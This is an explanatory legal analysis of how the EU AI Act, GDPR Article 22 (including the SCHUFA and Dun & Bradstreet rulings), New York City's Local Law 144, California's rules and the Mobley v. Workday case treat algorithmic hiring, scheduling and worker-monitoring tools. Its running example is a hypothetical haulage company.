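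An acceptance rate also does not show why people decline shifts. Someone who turns down early shifts because no bus runs at four in the morning gets the same rate as someone who dislikes getting up. The draft mentions the risk that behavioural allocation will structurally disadvantage certain groups, and a manager who sees only a percentage cannot notice this.

Even if many customers leave the new function switched off, the vendor would probably still have to treat the product as high-risk, because its own materials offer the listed use and the product's other uses don't change that. If the software instead has only a blank "priority" column and the haulage company fills it with punctuality scores from its own records, the company may have changed the intended purpose and taken on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1).

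### A manager who confirms every roster

Suppose the depot manager must confirm each roster before it takes effect. The product is still high-risk, because it ranks workers by their behaviour before she approves the roster. A neutral scheduler that only filled ordinary shifts would not fall under point 4(b) merely because a manager had to confirm its rosters.

A manager's confirmation is harder to assess when software proposes changes to the terms of work, since the company can argue that the manager decides and the software only advises. In paragraph 258, the European Commission defines a decision functionally, as any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects a worker's contractual position or working arrangements. A system is intended to make decisions if it makes them automatically or if a human formally decides but "significantly relies" on the system's output.

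For example, the neutral scheduler proposes moving six drivers to night shifts, and the manager clicks "approve". She formally makes the decision, but whether the software is intended to make such decisions depends on how much its design leads her to rely on it.

The draft has no measure of significant reliance. One way to judge it is to consider what the manager would have done without the output. If she would have had to work out the whole pattern herself, and has neither the figures nor the time, she relies heavily on the software. She relies on it much less if she has already agreed the move with the six drivers and uses the software only to check that enough licence holders remain on days. How often she changes a proposal is weaker evidence, since she may check every one carefully and find most sensible.

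The vendor has to judge this before release, largely from the design. A manager who sees a finished roster for 140 people and an "approve" button, with no reasons or alternatives, has little to consider except the result. If the screen shows three possible patterns and explains whom each would affect, she has more to decide, although the software still chose the options.

### Suggestions that workers can ignore

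The company also uses self-employed couriers, whom point 4(b) also covers. The software messages them that demand will probably be high in a certain area between one and two o'clock, based on the weather, past orders and traffic, but it doesn't assign them any work. The European Commission gives almost the same food delivery example and places it outside point 4(b).

The couriers in that example are free to ignore the message. The platform does not penalise them, keeps no specific register of who followed the suggestion, and does not reduce their access to later tasks. If couriers who ignored messages were offered fewer later tasks, the software would be allocating work based on behaviour. Keeping a register, even without penalties, could also bring the system into scope, because recording how each courier responds arguably monitors behaviour.

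Most delivery companies know where their couriers are, so they could work out afterwards who had ignored a message. The word "specific" suggests that ordinary location data doesn't matter as long as nobody uses it to do this. It also matters who receives the message, because software that told only the highest-rated couriers about a busy area would be distributing opportunities to earn based on behaviour, even though each courier could still ignore the message.

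Under a footnote in the draft, a system can set customer prices dynamically without falling within point 4(b), as long as it does not structure or influence employment conditions such as pay. But where couriers receive a share of the price, nearly every price change affects their pay, so this exception may help few platforms.

### Warnings that only the worker sees

Under paragraph 274, monitoring or evaluating workers is a separate high-risk category, which applies even if no decision follows and pay and hours are unaffected. The Act refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" performance and behaviour, but the European Commission, citing recital 57, considers either activity enough if the system does it systematically. If the company adds a dashboard to its neutral scheduler that rates each driver by deliveries per hour, the product becomes high-risk, even if the ratings don't affect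 the roster and no manager has ever acted on them.

Without limits, this category could cover a large share of workplace software. The draft excludes systems that employers use exclusively to meet external legal obligations, and those that serve purely medical or safety purposes or protect company property. The haulage company may therefore check its drivers' hours against the legal limits if it does not also use the results to judge their performance.

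Paragraph 278 adds an exclusion for software that supports workers in their tasks. The software must flag possible problems only to the worker, and its design must not pressure people to produce more. The scheduler meets these conditions if it warns a driver, and nobody else, that he is heading for the wrong depot.

The software observes the driver's behaviour, but his employer doesn't learn of the mistake and cannot hold it against him. The system is outside point 4(b), so it does not depend on the filter. The rule on profiling therefore doesn't affect it, and the vendor has nothing to register.

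A court might not accept an exception for warnings that never reach the employer, because the Act's wording contains no exception based on who receives the output. Such an exception would still suit the purpose of the entry. The European Commission justifies the strict rules partly by the imbalance of power at work, and these warnings add little to the employer's power.

The exclusion applies only if the software does not alert "any other person within the employer organisation". A weekly summary for the depot manager would end the exclusion. It would be doubtful if the vendor kept a log that the company could request.

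One of the draft's examples is unclear on this point. A courier company's system tracks parcels and reports departures from the expected route only to "the employee in charge". The example fits the rule if that employee is the driver, but if it is a dispatcher, somebody else learns that the driver left the route. The European Commission calls the monitoring incidental to smooth deliveries and adds, in a footnote, that the system must not also be intended for performance assessment.

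The rule against pressure is also uncertain. Under paragraph 278, software may compare a salesperson's sales with the company average if it notifies only her. If she regularly learns that she is below average, she may well feel pressure to sell more, whatever the designers intended.

### Intended purpose and actual practice

The table is based on the assumption that a provider can classify the scheduler from its design and documentation, since paragraph 70 makes the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". But, as with the background checks on job applicants, the European Commission supports several of its examples with facts about what happens after release.

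In one example, a ride-hailing platform calculates fares and adjusts each driver's pay multiplier based on acceptance rates, passenger ratings and completion times. Humans formally oversee the system, but in practice the algorithm alone determines pay "and appeals rarely alter outcomes". In another, a public administration uses a system to assign teachers or doctors to posts after a competitive examination. The European Commission notes that appeals are possible but the administration relies on the system to finalise placements.

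A provider cannot know before release how often appeals will succeed. If success rates determined the risk class, two platforms could buy identical pay software, yet only one might have a high-risk system. The class could also change whenever a platform appointed more generous appeals staff.

Even so, some readers treat a system's actual influence on employment decisions as decisive. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), an article for employers on a legal directory's website, calls this the draft's "key consideration". This reading fits the examples but is hard to reconcile with paragraph 70.

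The ride-hailing software adjusts pay automatically and in real time, so its purpose is to make decisions about pay. It would be high-risk even if half the appeals succeeded, so the example does not really need the remark about appeals. Likewise, the public administration's system is designed to generate final assignment lists. The European Commission probably mentions what happens in practice to answer the argument that an appeals procedure leaves the decision to people.

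That explanation doesn't work for "significantly relies", because reliance depends on what managers do. Suppose the vendor sells the neutral scheduler as a planning aid that proposes changes to regular shift patterns, and its manual instructs managers to consult everyone affected and consider alternatives before they decide. At first they do. A year later the software and manual are the same, but the company has cut two planning jobs and managers approve the proposals within minutes, including moves to night work.

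If classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, the system stays in its original class and the company has no high-risk duties. If it depends on how the system is used in practice, someone must have those duties, because the software now makes decisions about working time. The vendor could object that the company ignored clear instructions. The company could answer that it still uses the product to plan shifts and so has not modified its purpose under Article 25(1)(c).

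The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that users of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose, because they determine the specific use, and that they may take on the provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. The definition in Article 3 suggests otherwise, and the argument is weaker still for a scheduler, whose provider has described its narrow function.

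As with the recruitment tools, the two readings are easier to reconcile if how a system is marketed and used counts as evidence of its purpose. A vendor that advertises "next month's shifts in five minutes" could hardly rely on a manual that requires several days of consultation. If most customers approve proposals unread and the vendor knowingly keeps selling the same design, an authority could reasonably infer that the vendor intends such use, though one careless customer would be much weaker evidence.

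For employers, the same approach would distinguish company policy from managers' habits. If head office tells depots to adopt every proposal unchanged, or leaves them too few planners to examine any, it has in effect chosen to let the software decide. That is a reasonable basis for saying that it has modified the intended purpose. Managers who stop checking proposals when they have been told to check them are closer to misusing the tool than to giving it a new purpose.

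The draft does not set out this solution, and it leaves a gap. If managers come to rely on the software out of habit, it may shape people's working hours without anyone owing the high-risk duties. The transitional rule could widen the gap, because it exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. Adding punctuality scores to the roster could be such a change, but a manager's growing habit of approving rosters unread does not change the design.

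An employer that notices this habit can restore the conditions in the manual, which may mean hiring planners again or giving managers more time. Training can also help, and Legal 500 notes that employers must already ensure that staff who use AI understand how it works and its risks. Or the company can accept that the software decides and ask the vendor whether it will support that use as high-risk. Continuing as before while citing the manual is harder to defend, because the company's approval records may show that nobody follows the manual.

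Other laws may apply however the AI Act classifies the product. Legal 500 advises employers in Germany to check whether the works council has co-determination rights, particularly if the system can monitor performance or behaviour. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions depends on what people actually contribute to a decision, so a company cannot rely on a manual that requires careful review if its managers never do that review.

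## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as the decision

The AI Act classifies a ranking tool or scheduler mainly by its provider's intended use, but whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends much more on how people use the output. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. In it, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a company that only supplies a score can itself have made a decision. According to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

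### A refused loan

SCHUFA tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. It calculates a person's score by assuming that they will behave like others with the same characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

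She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The answer affected what OQ could find out. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made the decision, SCHUFA did not owe her this information, and the bank could not give it to her because it had received only the finished score.

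### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. The article is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects.

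There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and a *controller*, which is an organisation that determines why and how to process personal data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An employer will find it hard to rely on any of these exceptions. A recruiter at the haulage company could read all 400 applications in a week or two, so the company would struggle to show that automatic rejection is necessary. A company with 40,000 applications would have a better argument. Consent is doubtful if applicants have to tick a box before anyone will consider them. The remaining exception requires a law that authorises this kind of decision.

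The controller must provide safeguards even when an exception applies. If it relies on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a national law, the CJEU expects that law to guarantee the same rights and to require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. Article 22(4) also limits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership.

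For job applicants, these safeguards are a poor substitute for having a person decide in the first place. A rejected applicant has to find out that software rejected her and then ask for a review, and by then the company may have filled the vacancy.

### Why the score was the decision

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under recital 71 the term may include "a measure". The CJEU considered the term broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.

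To decide whether the automation condition was met, the judges examined how SCHUFA had produced the score, not how the bank had handled the loan application. The condition was met because calculating the score was profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question described it as automated. Whether a bank employee had signed the refusal did not matter at this stage.

To assess the score's effect on the applicant, the CJEU considered how the bank used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score played "a determining role" and held that producing it was itself an automated decision. The ruling applies where the recipient "draws strongly" on the score.

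One could object that "solely" now means very little. Almost all scoring is automated, so nearly any score would count as solely automated, and a loan officer's involvement would be only evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score. Many people would say that a decision involving a loan officer is, by definition, not solely automated.

The CJEU feared that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to avoid. One company could calculate the score and call it preparatory, while another took the formal decision. The person affected would then face the same gap in protection as OQ, since only the agency could explain the score but the bank had made the decision. This seems a good reason to accept a somewhat strained reading of "solely".

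A bank that weighs the score against other evidence, and often lends to people with low scores, does not draw strongly on it. But the judges set no minimum refusal rate. "In almost all cases" describes what happened at this bank, and a lender that refused 70 per cent of low-scoring applicants could not tell from the judgment whether it was drawing strongly on the score.

OQ did not win her case in Luxembourg either, because the Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether a German provision on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did. The court seriously doubted this, since the provision regulates the use of a score and not its production. If the provision was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have infringed the prohibition.

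### A vendor's candidate score

The judgment concerns credit, so applying it to hiring requires an analogy. The analogy is fairly easy to draw because Recital 71 names online credit applications and online recruitment together. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on what it meant for AI. *Hamburg*, an item from the legal news service DataGuidance, reports the commissioner's observation that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions.

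The closest parallel would be a recruitment platform that keeps its own profiles of jobseekers, scores them and sends the scores to the haulage company, which rejects nearly everyone below 50. The platform would then be making automated decisions and would need an exception under Article 22. The exception for contracts might apply even though the platform has no employment contract to offer, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", which might include the haulage company. If an applicant asked for human intervention, the platform's staff could correct a wrong score but could not give her an interview, so the two companies would have to organise the review together.

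Most scoring tools probably work differently. The vendor usually processes applications on the employer's instructions, which makes it a *processor* under the GDPR. The employer is then the controller for both the score and the hiring decision. It could argue that SCHUFA does not apply, because the ruling is about an agency that passes a score to a separate controller.

The argument that SCHUFA applies only to separate controllers has some support in the judgment, because the risk that nobody can explain the score is smaller when one company is responsible for both the scoring and the final decision. But the broad meaning of "decision" doesn't depend on how many companies are involved. If the argument were right, an employer could avoid Article 22 by scoring candidates in-house and having a recruiter approve the results. A national court would have good reason to extend the judgment to in-house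 scoring.

The court would then have to find out how strongly the haulage company relies on the score, and the evidence that was so important in SCHUFA would be less useful. The company invites thirty of 400 applicants to interview, so it rejects 92.5 per cent of them whatever method it uses. Nearly all low-scoring applicants would be rejected even if the recruiter chose at random.

It would be more informative to look at who succeeds. If the invitations had nothing to do with the scores, the forty highest-ranked applicants could expect about three of the thirty. If they received all thirty, there would clearly be a connection, though the recruiter might have read every file and simply agreed with the tool. To distinguish agreement from reliance, the court would need to know:

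- whether the software hides or rejects applicants below a certain score;
- which files the recruiter opened, and whether she had already seen the scores;
- what the company told its recruiters to do about low scores;
- how often they invited low-scoring applicants, and for what reasons.

Controllers must be able to show that they comply with the GDPR's principles, so a company that keeps no such records is in a weak position. The cases that Uber and Ola drivers brought concern what a reviewer has to do before her involvement counts.

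The answer could differ between applicants for the same job. Suppose the recruiter studies only the fifty highest-ranked files. The applicant ranked 212th can say that the score decided his case, however carefully she assessed those fifty. SCHUFA supports his claim, because the crucial finding concerned what happened to people with insufficient scores, and the judges did not ask how the bank treated the others.

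### The explanation a person needs

A later scoring case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals with what people are entitled to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had indicated that she could not afford it.

The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Judging by the score it disclosed, her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK took them to court, and the judges had to decide exactly what the agency should disclose.

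Their expert proposed requiring the agency to disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The CJEU reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding why it was made, so the GDPR gives them a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain its system even if it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her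 how far the result would have changed with different data.

The haulage company might tell an applicant that she scored 41, that it invited people with 60 or more, and that she would have scored 66 without a fourteen-month gap in her employment. She could answer that she was on parental leave or that the dates were wrong. If the company told her only that its software had assessed her skills and experience, she would have nothing to dispute.

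Such an explanation can still leave a lot out. A tool that learns from earlier hires may combine many features of a CV, and if several changes would have raised the score, the company can choose which to mention. The applicant also does not learn whether the tool marks down women more often than men for employment gaps, because finding that out requires comparing results across many applicants.

Companies cannot refuse to explain simply by invoking trade secrets. A company that considers information protected must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access where access would compromise a trade secret. An employer therefore needs a contract that obliges the vendor to supply the information needed for an explanation, because it may otherwise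 be unable to get information that it must give applicants.

This right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. If the recruiter really decides, an applicant can still request her personal data, which should include the score, but the GDPR does not guarantee her the same explanation of how the tool reached it. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision, even if a human made it.

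### Two tests with different results

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act without producing any solely automated decision. In the version of the ranking tool that shows its scores only after the recruiter has written her own shortlist, she reads all 400 files and rarely changes her mind after seeing the scores. The tool is still high-risk, but Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict her decisions because she does not draw strongly on the scores.

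Article 22 can apply to very simple software even when the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. The haulage company has a script that immediately sends a rejection to anyone who hasn't ticked "driving licence" on an online form. The script is probably not an AI system, so the high-risk rules would not cover it. But Article 22 requires only automated processing, not AI, and losing the chance of a job is a significant effect.

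Article 22 does not require a decision to evaluate personal aspects, and it treats profiling as only one form of automated processing. The company could still object that recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" and that a licence check evaluates nothing, but this objection is weak. The safeguards can also be useful here, because an applicant with a foreign licence may leave the box empty when the form asks for a national licence number, and a person could correct this in a minute.

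Under the AI Act, the provider classifies a system before release, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each decision. Use of the same software may therefore comply with Article 22 for one vacancy and breach it for the next, when the recruiter is too busy to open the files. "Draws strongly" also seems to require more than the AI Act's "material influence", because a score can change some outcomes without determining nearly all of them.

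### The proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider reform of EU data law. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already in force. The amendment would allow automated decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22 even where a human could have made them.

Supporters regard the proposal as a useful clarification of Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argues that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objects that it would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

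Much of the dispute concerns the word "necessary" in the contract exception. In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026) in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, EDRi's policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal warned against judging necessity by how a company has designed its service, because a company could then justify automation simply by pointing to a business model that depends on it. The haulage company, for instance, would still have to show why the contract requires automatic rejection, but the most obvious argument against it, that a recruiter could read the CVs instead, would no longer be enough.

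The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through digital platforms some separate protection. Its rules on human review also cover decisions that automated systems only support (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*). Weakening the GDPR would not repeal those rules, but Ponce Del Castillo argues that it could leave workers with fewer ways to obtain information and evidence.

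The Commission's change may not survive. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the first compromise text discussed by the member states no longer contained it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, mentions automated decisions in its summary of the changes to the GDPR. This is consistent with the member states having dropped the amendment but does not prove it.

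Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In late November, the Parliament had still not adopted the position it needed for negotiations with the Council, so the present Article 22 continues to apply.

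## New York City and California: laws that turn on how much the human decides

Certain rules in New York City and California depend on how much of the decision people make themselves, so adding a human reviewer can take a tool outside those rules. One employer may therefore have to comply while another using identical software does not. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer does not take a recruitment tool out of the high-risk class.

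### New York City's definition

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), defines as software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help employers make employment decisions, and that substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making.

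Read broadly, "substantially assist" could cover any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The department narrowed it in an implementing rule, which a law firm summarises in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A score or ranking counts only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on it exclusively;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
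- uses it to overrule a different conclusion that people or other factors had led to.

Suppose the haulage company hires for an office in New York and combines the tool's score with a written test and years of experience. If the score counts for 40 per cent and the others for 30 per cent each, the law applies. If all three count equally, the company can say the law doesn't apply, although the score has almost as much influence. The company sets these weights itself, can change them at any time and doesn't have to publish them.

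Many recruiters don't assign weights to the factors they consider. If our recruiter reads down the ranking and stops after fifty files, she has arguably relied on the ranking alone to reject everyone else. DCWP supports that argument, since it treats screening at any stage as an employment decision. The company could reply that the ranking only determined the order in which she read. The company is also the first to decide which description is right.

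The law is narrower than the AI Act in another respect. It does not cover software that searches a CV bank or invites people to apply, because it counts only people who have applied for a specific position as candidates.

### The audit and the notice

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates *impact ratios* by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool advances 50 of 200 men (25 per cent) and 36 of 200 women (18 per cent), the impact ratio for women is 18 divided by 25, or 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look.

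Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but under this law it may publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job, provided it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that pooling blurs the differences between positions. Suppose a tool advanced 50 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women for one vacancy, then 36 of 200 men and 50 of 200 women for another. The combined figures would be 86 of 400 for each sex, a ratio of 1.0, even though the tool favoured men for the first job and women for the second.

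At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use one and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. DCWP requires only instructions for requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws, and Wright and colleagues point out that an employer need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires one. Most people can therefore avoid the tool only by not applying. DLA Piper overstates what applicants get when it describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative process or an accommodation.

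### What 391 employers published

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find these documents. They trained 155 Cornell University students and gave them up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The 391 employers were a random sample from a longer list, drawn mostly from organisations that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

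Eighteen employers had posted an audit report and thirteen a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, fourteen had posted a report and twelve a notice. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and because the students didn't submit applications, they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The researchers call the situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no document cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. They give seven possible reasons for a missing document, and the employer's legal position depends on which reason applies. They therefore reject the conclusion that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law.

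| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
| --- | --- |
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It uses one and has judged it out of scope | Only if that judgement is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
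| It sends the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 253 had no audit report that anyone could find. If all 253 used tools covered by the law, about 5 per cent of the employers required to publish an audit report had done so. If none of them did, the figure was 100 per cent. Nothing in the public record narrows this range. A published report doesn't prove that the law applied, because one employer introduced its audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

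The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That may have been true, but an applicant cannot check it and has no formal way to challenge it.

Some evidence suggests that employers withheld unfavourable results. Of 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold an audit, because the law's penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The researchers acknowledge that none of this proves concealment in any particular case.

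A year later, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. This was more than the previous year's count, though nobody knows how many audits there should have been.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The city might have settled the question by investigating. But in a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

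The department relied mainly on complaints, but callers had trouble making them. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of those about hiring tools were misrouted, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article for a consultancy that sells bias audits. Correct routing would have helped only applicants who knew that a covered tool had assessed them.

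The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The difference reflects badly on the department. But these companies had all published audits, so we can learn much less from the review about employers that published nothing.

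The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising better complaint handling and more thorough reviews. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask silent employers which tools they use but has chosen not to.

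### California's test of human involvement

The state privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), has written a more demanding test. Its regulations apply when a business makes a significant decision using technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, these include decisions about employment, independent contracting opportunities and compensation.

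A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, a reviewer's involvement counts only if she does three things:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
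- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any one of these is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement, according to Kegler Brown, another law firm. A recruiter who studies the files and can invite anyone still fails the test if nobody has explained to her what a score of 41 means. An experienced recruiter who needs head office's permission to depart from the ranking also fails.

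New York's rule depends on how much weight the score carries, while California's depends on the quality of the human review. If a recruiter understands the tool, reads each file properly and then gives the score more weight than anything else, her use of the tool falls within New York's definition. It probably falls outside California's, because she has met all three conditions.

The agency's earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions (Reed and Favagehi, of the law firm Paul Hastings), which would probably have included many scoring tools even when a person carefully reviewed the scores. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued in February 2025 that the agency had exceeded its powers and that the right to opt out should cover only decisions made without human involvement. In May the agency dropped the wider wording.

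Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will then have to notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. An article in the National Law Review, a legal news site, describes human involvement as an exception that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities". A company that takes this advice seriously will train its recruiters and give them time to read. But the three conditions set no minimum time per application, so a company could hold one training session, write the recruiter's authority into a policy and give her one afternoon to review 400 applications.

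### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, a person must corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* summarises the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

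Suppose the haulage company's software gives a driver a low reliability score and recommends dismissal. A manager who simply approves this breaks the law. If she relies primarily on the score, she must check it, and she may find that half the late arrivals were on days when the depot gate was broken. An employer may not use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the check supports the score and the company dismisses the driver, it must tell him in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. He can then ask for a description of the data about him that the system used.

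The Act requires human involvement. Its definition of an automated decision system includes software that merely assists human judgement, as long as it materially affects people, so a manager's participation doesn't exempt the software. But the company's duties depend on whether it "primarily relies" on the software, a term the Act doesn't define. An employer that says it gave the score slightly less weight than the supervisor's opinion may avoid both the check and the notice.

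The Act does not protect rejected applicants. A broader bill with the same name, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and would have applied to contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

Illinois, by contrast, has required employers since 1 January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI for certain employment purposes. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that draft rules would require notice whenever AI influences or facilitates a covered decision, including CV screening. Under that wording, employers would have to give notice even if a person carefully reviewed the AI's output.

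### Mobley v. Workday

How much the human decides also matters in discrimination claims against companies that make hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use its recruiting platform, and they rejected him every time. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions.

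Federal anti-discrimination statutes treat an employer's agent as an employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an employer's agent. She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and held that Mobley had plausibly alleged the second kind. By that distinction, the haulage company's scoring tool takes part in the hiring decision, while its script that rejects anyone without a driving licence only applies a rule the company set.

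The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so she took Mobley's allegations as true. No court has yet found that Workday's software rejected anyone unlawfully. The company told ITPro that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control (*'The claims in the suit are false'*).

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint against Workday, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Claims under California law can proceed even when the jobs and applicants are outside the state. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the plaintiffs alleged that the scoring and rejections came from operations in California, not just that the company has its head office there.

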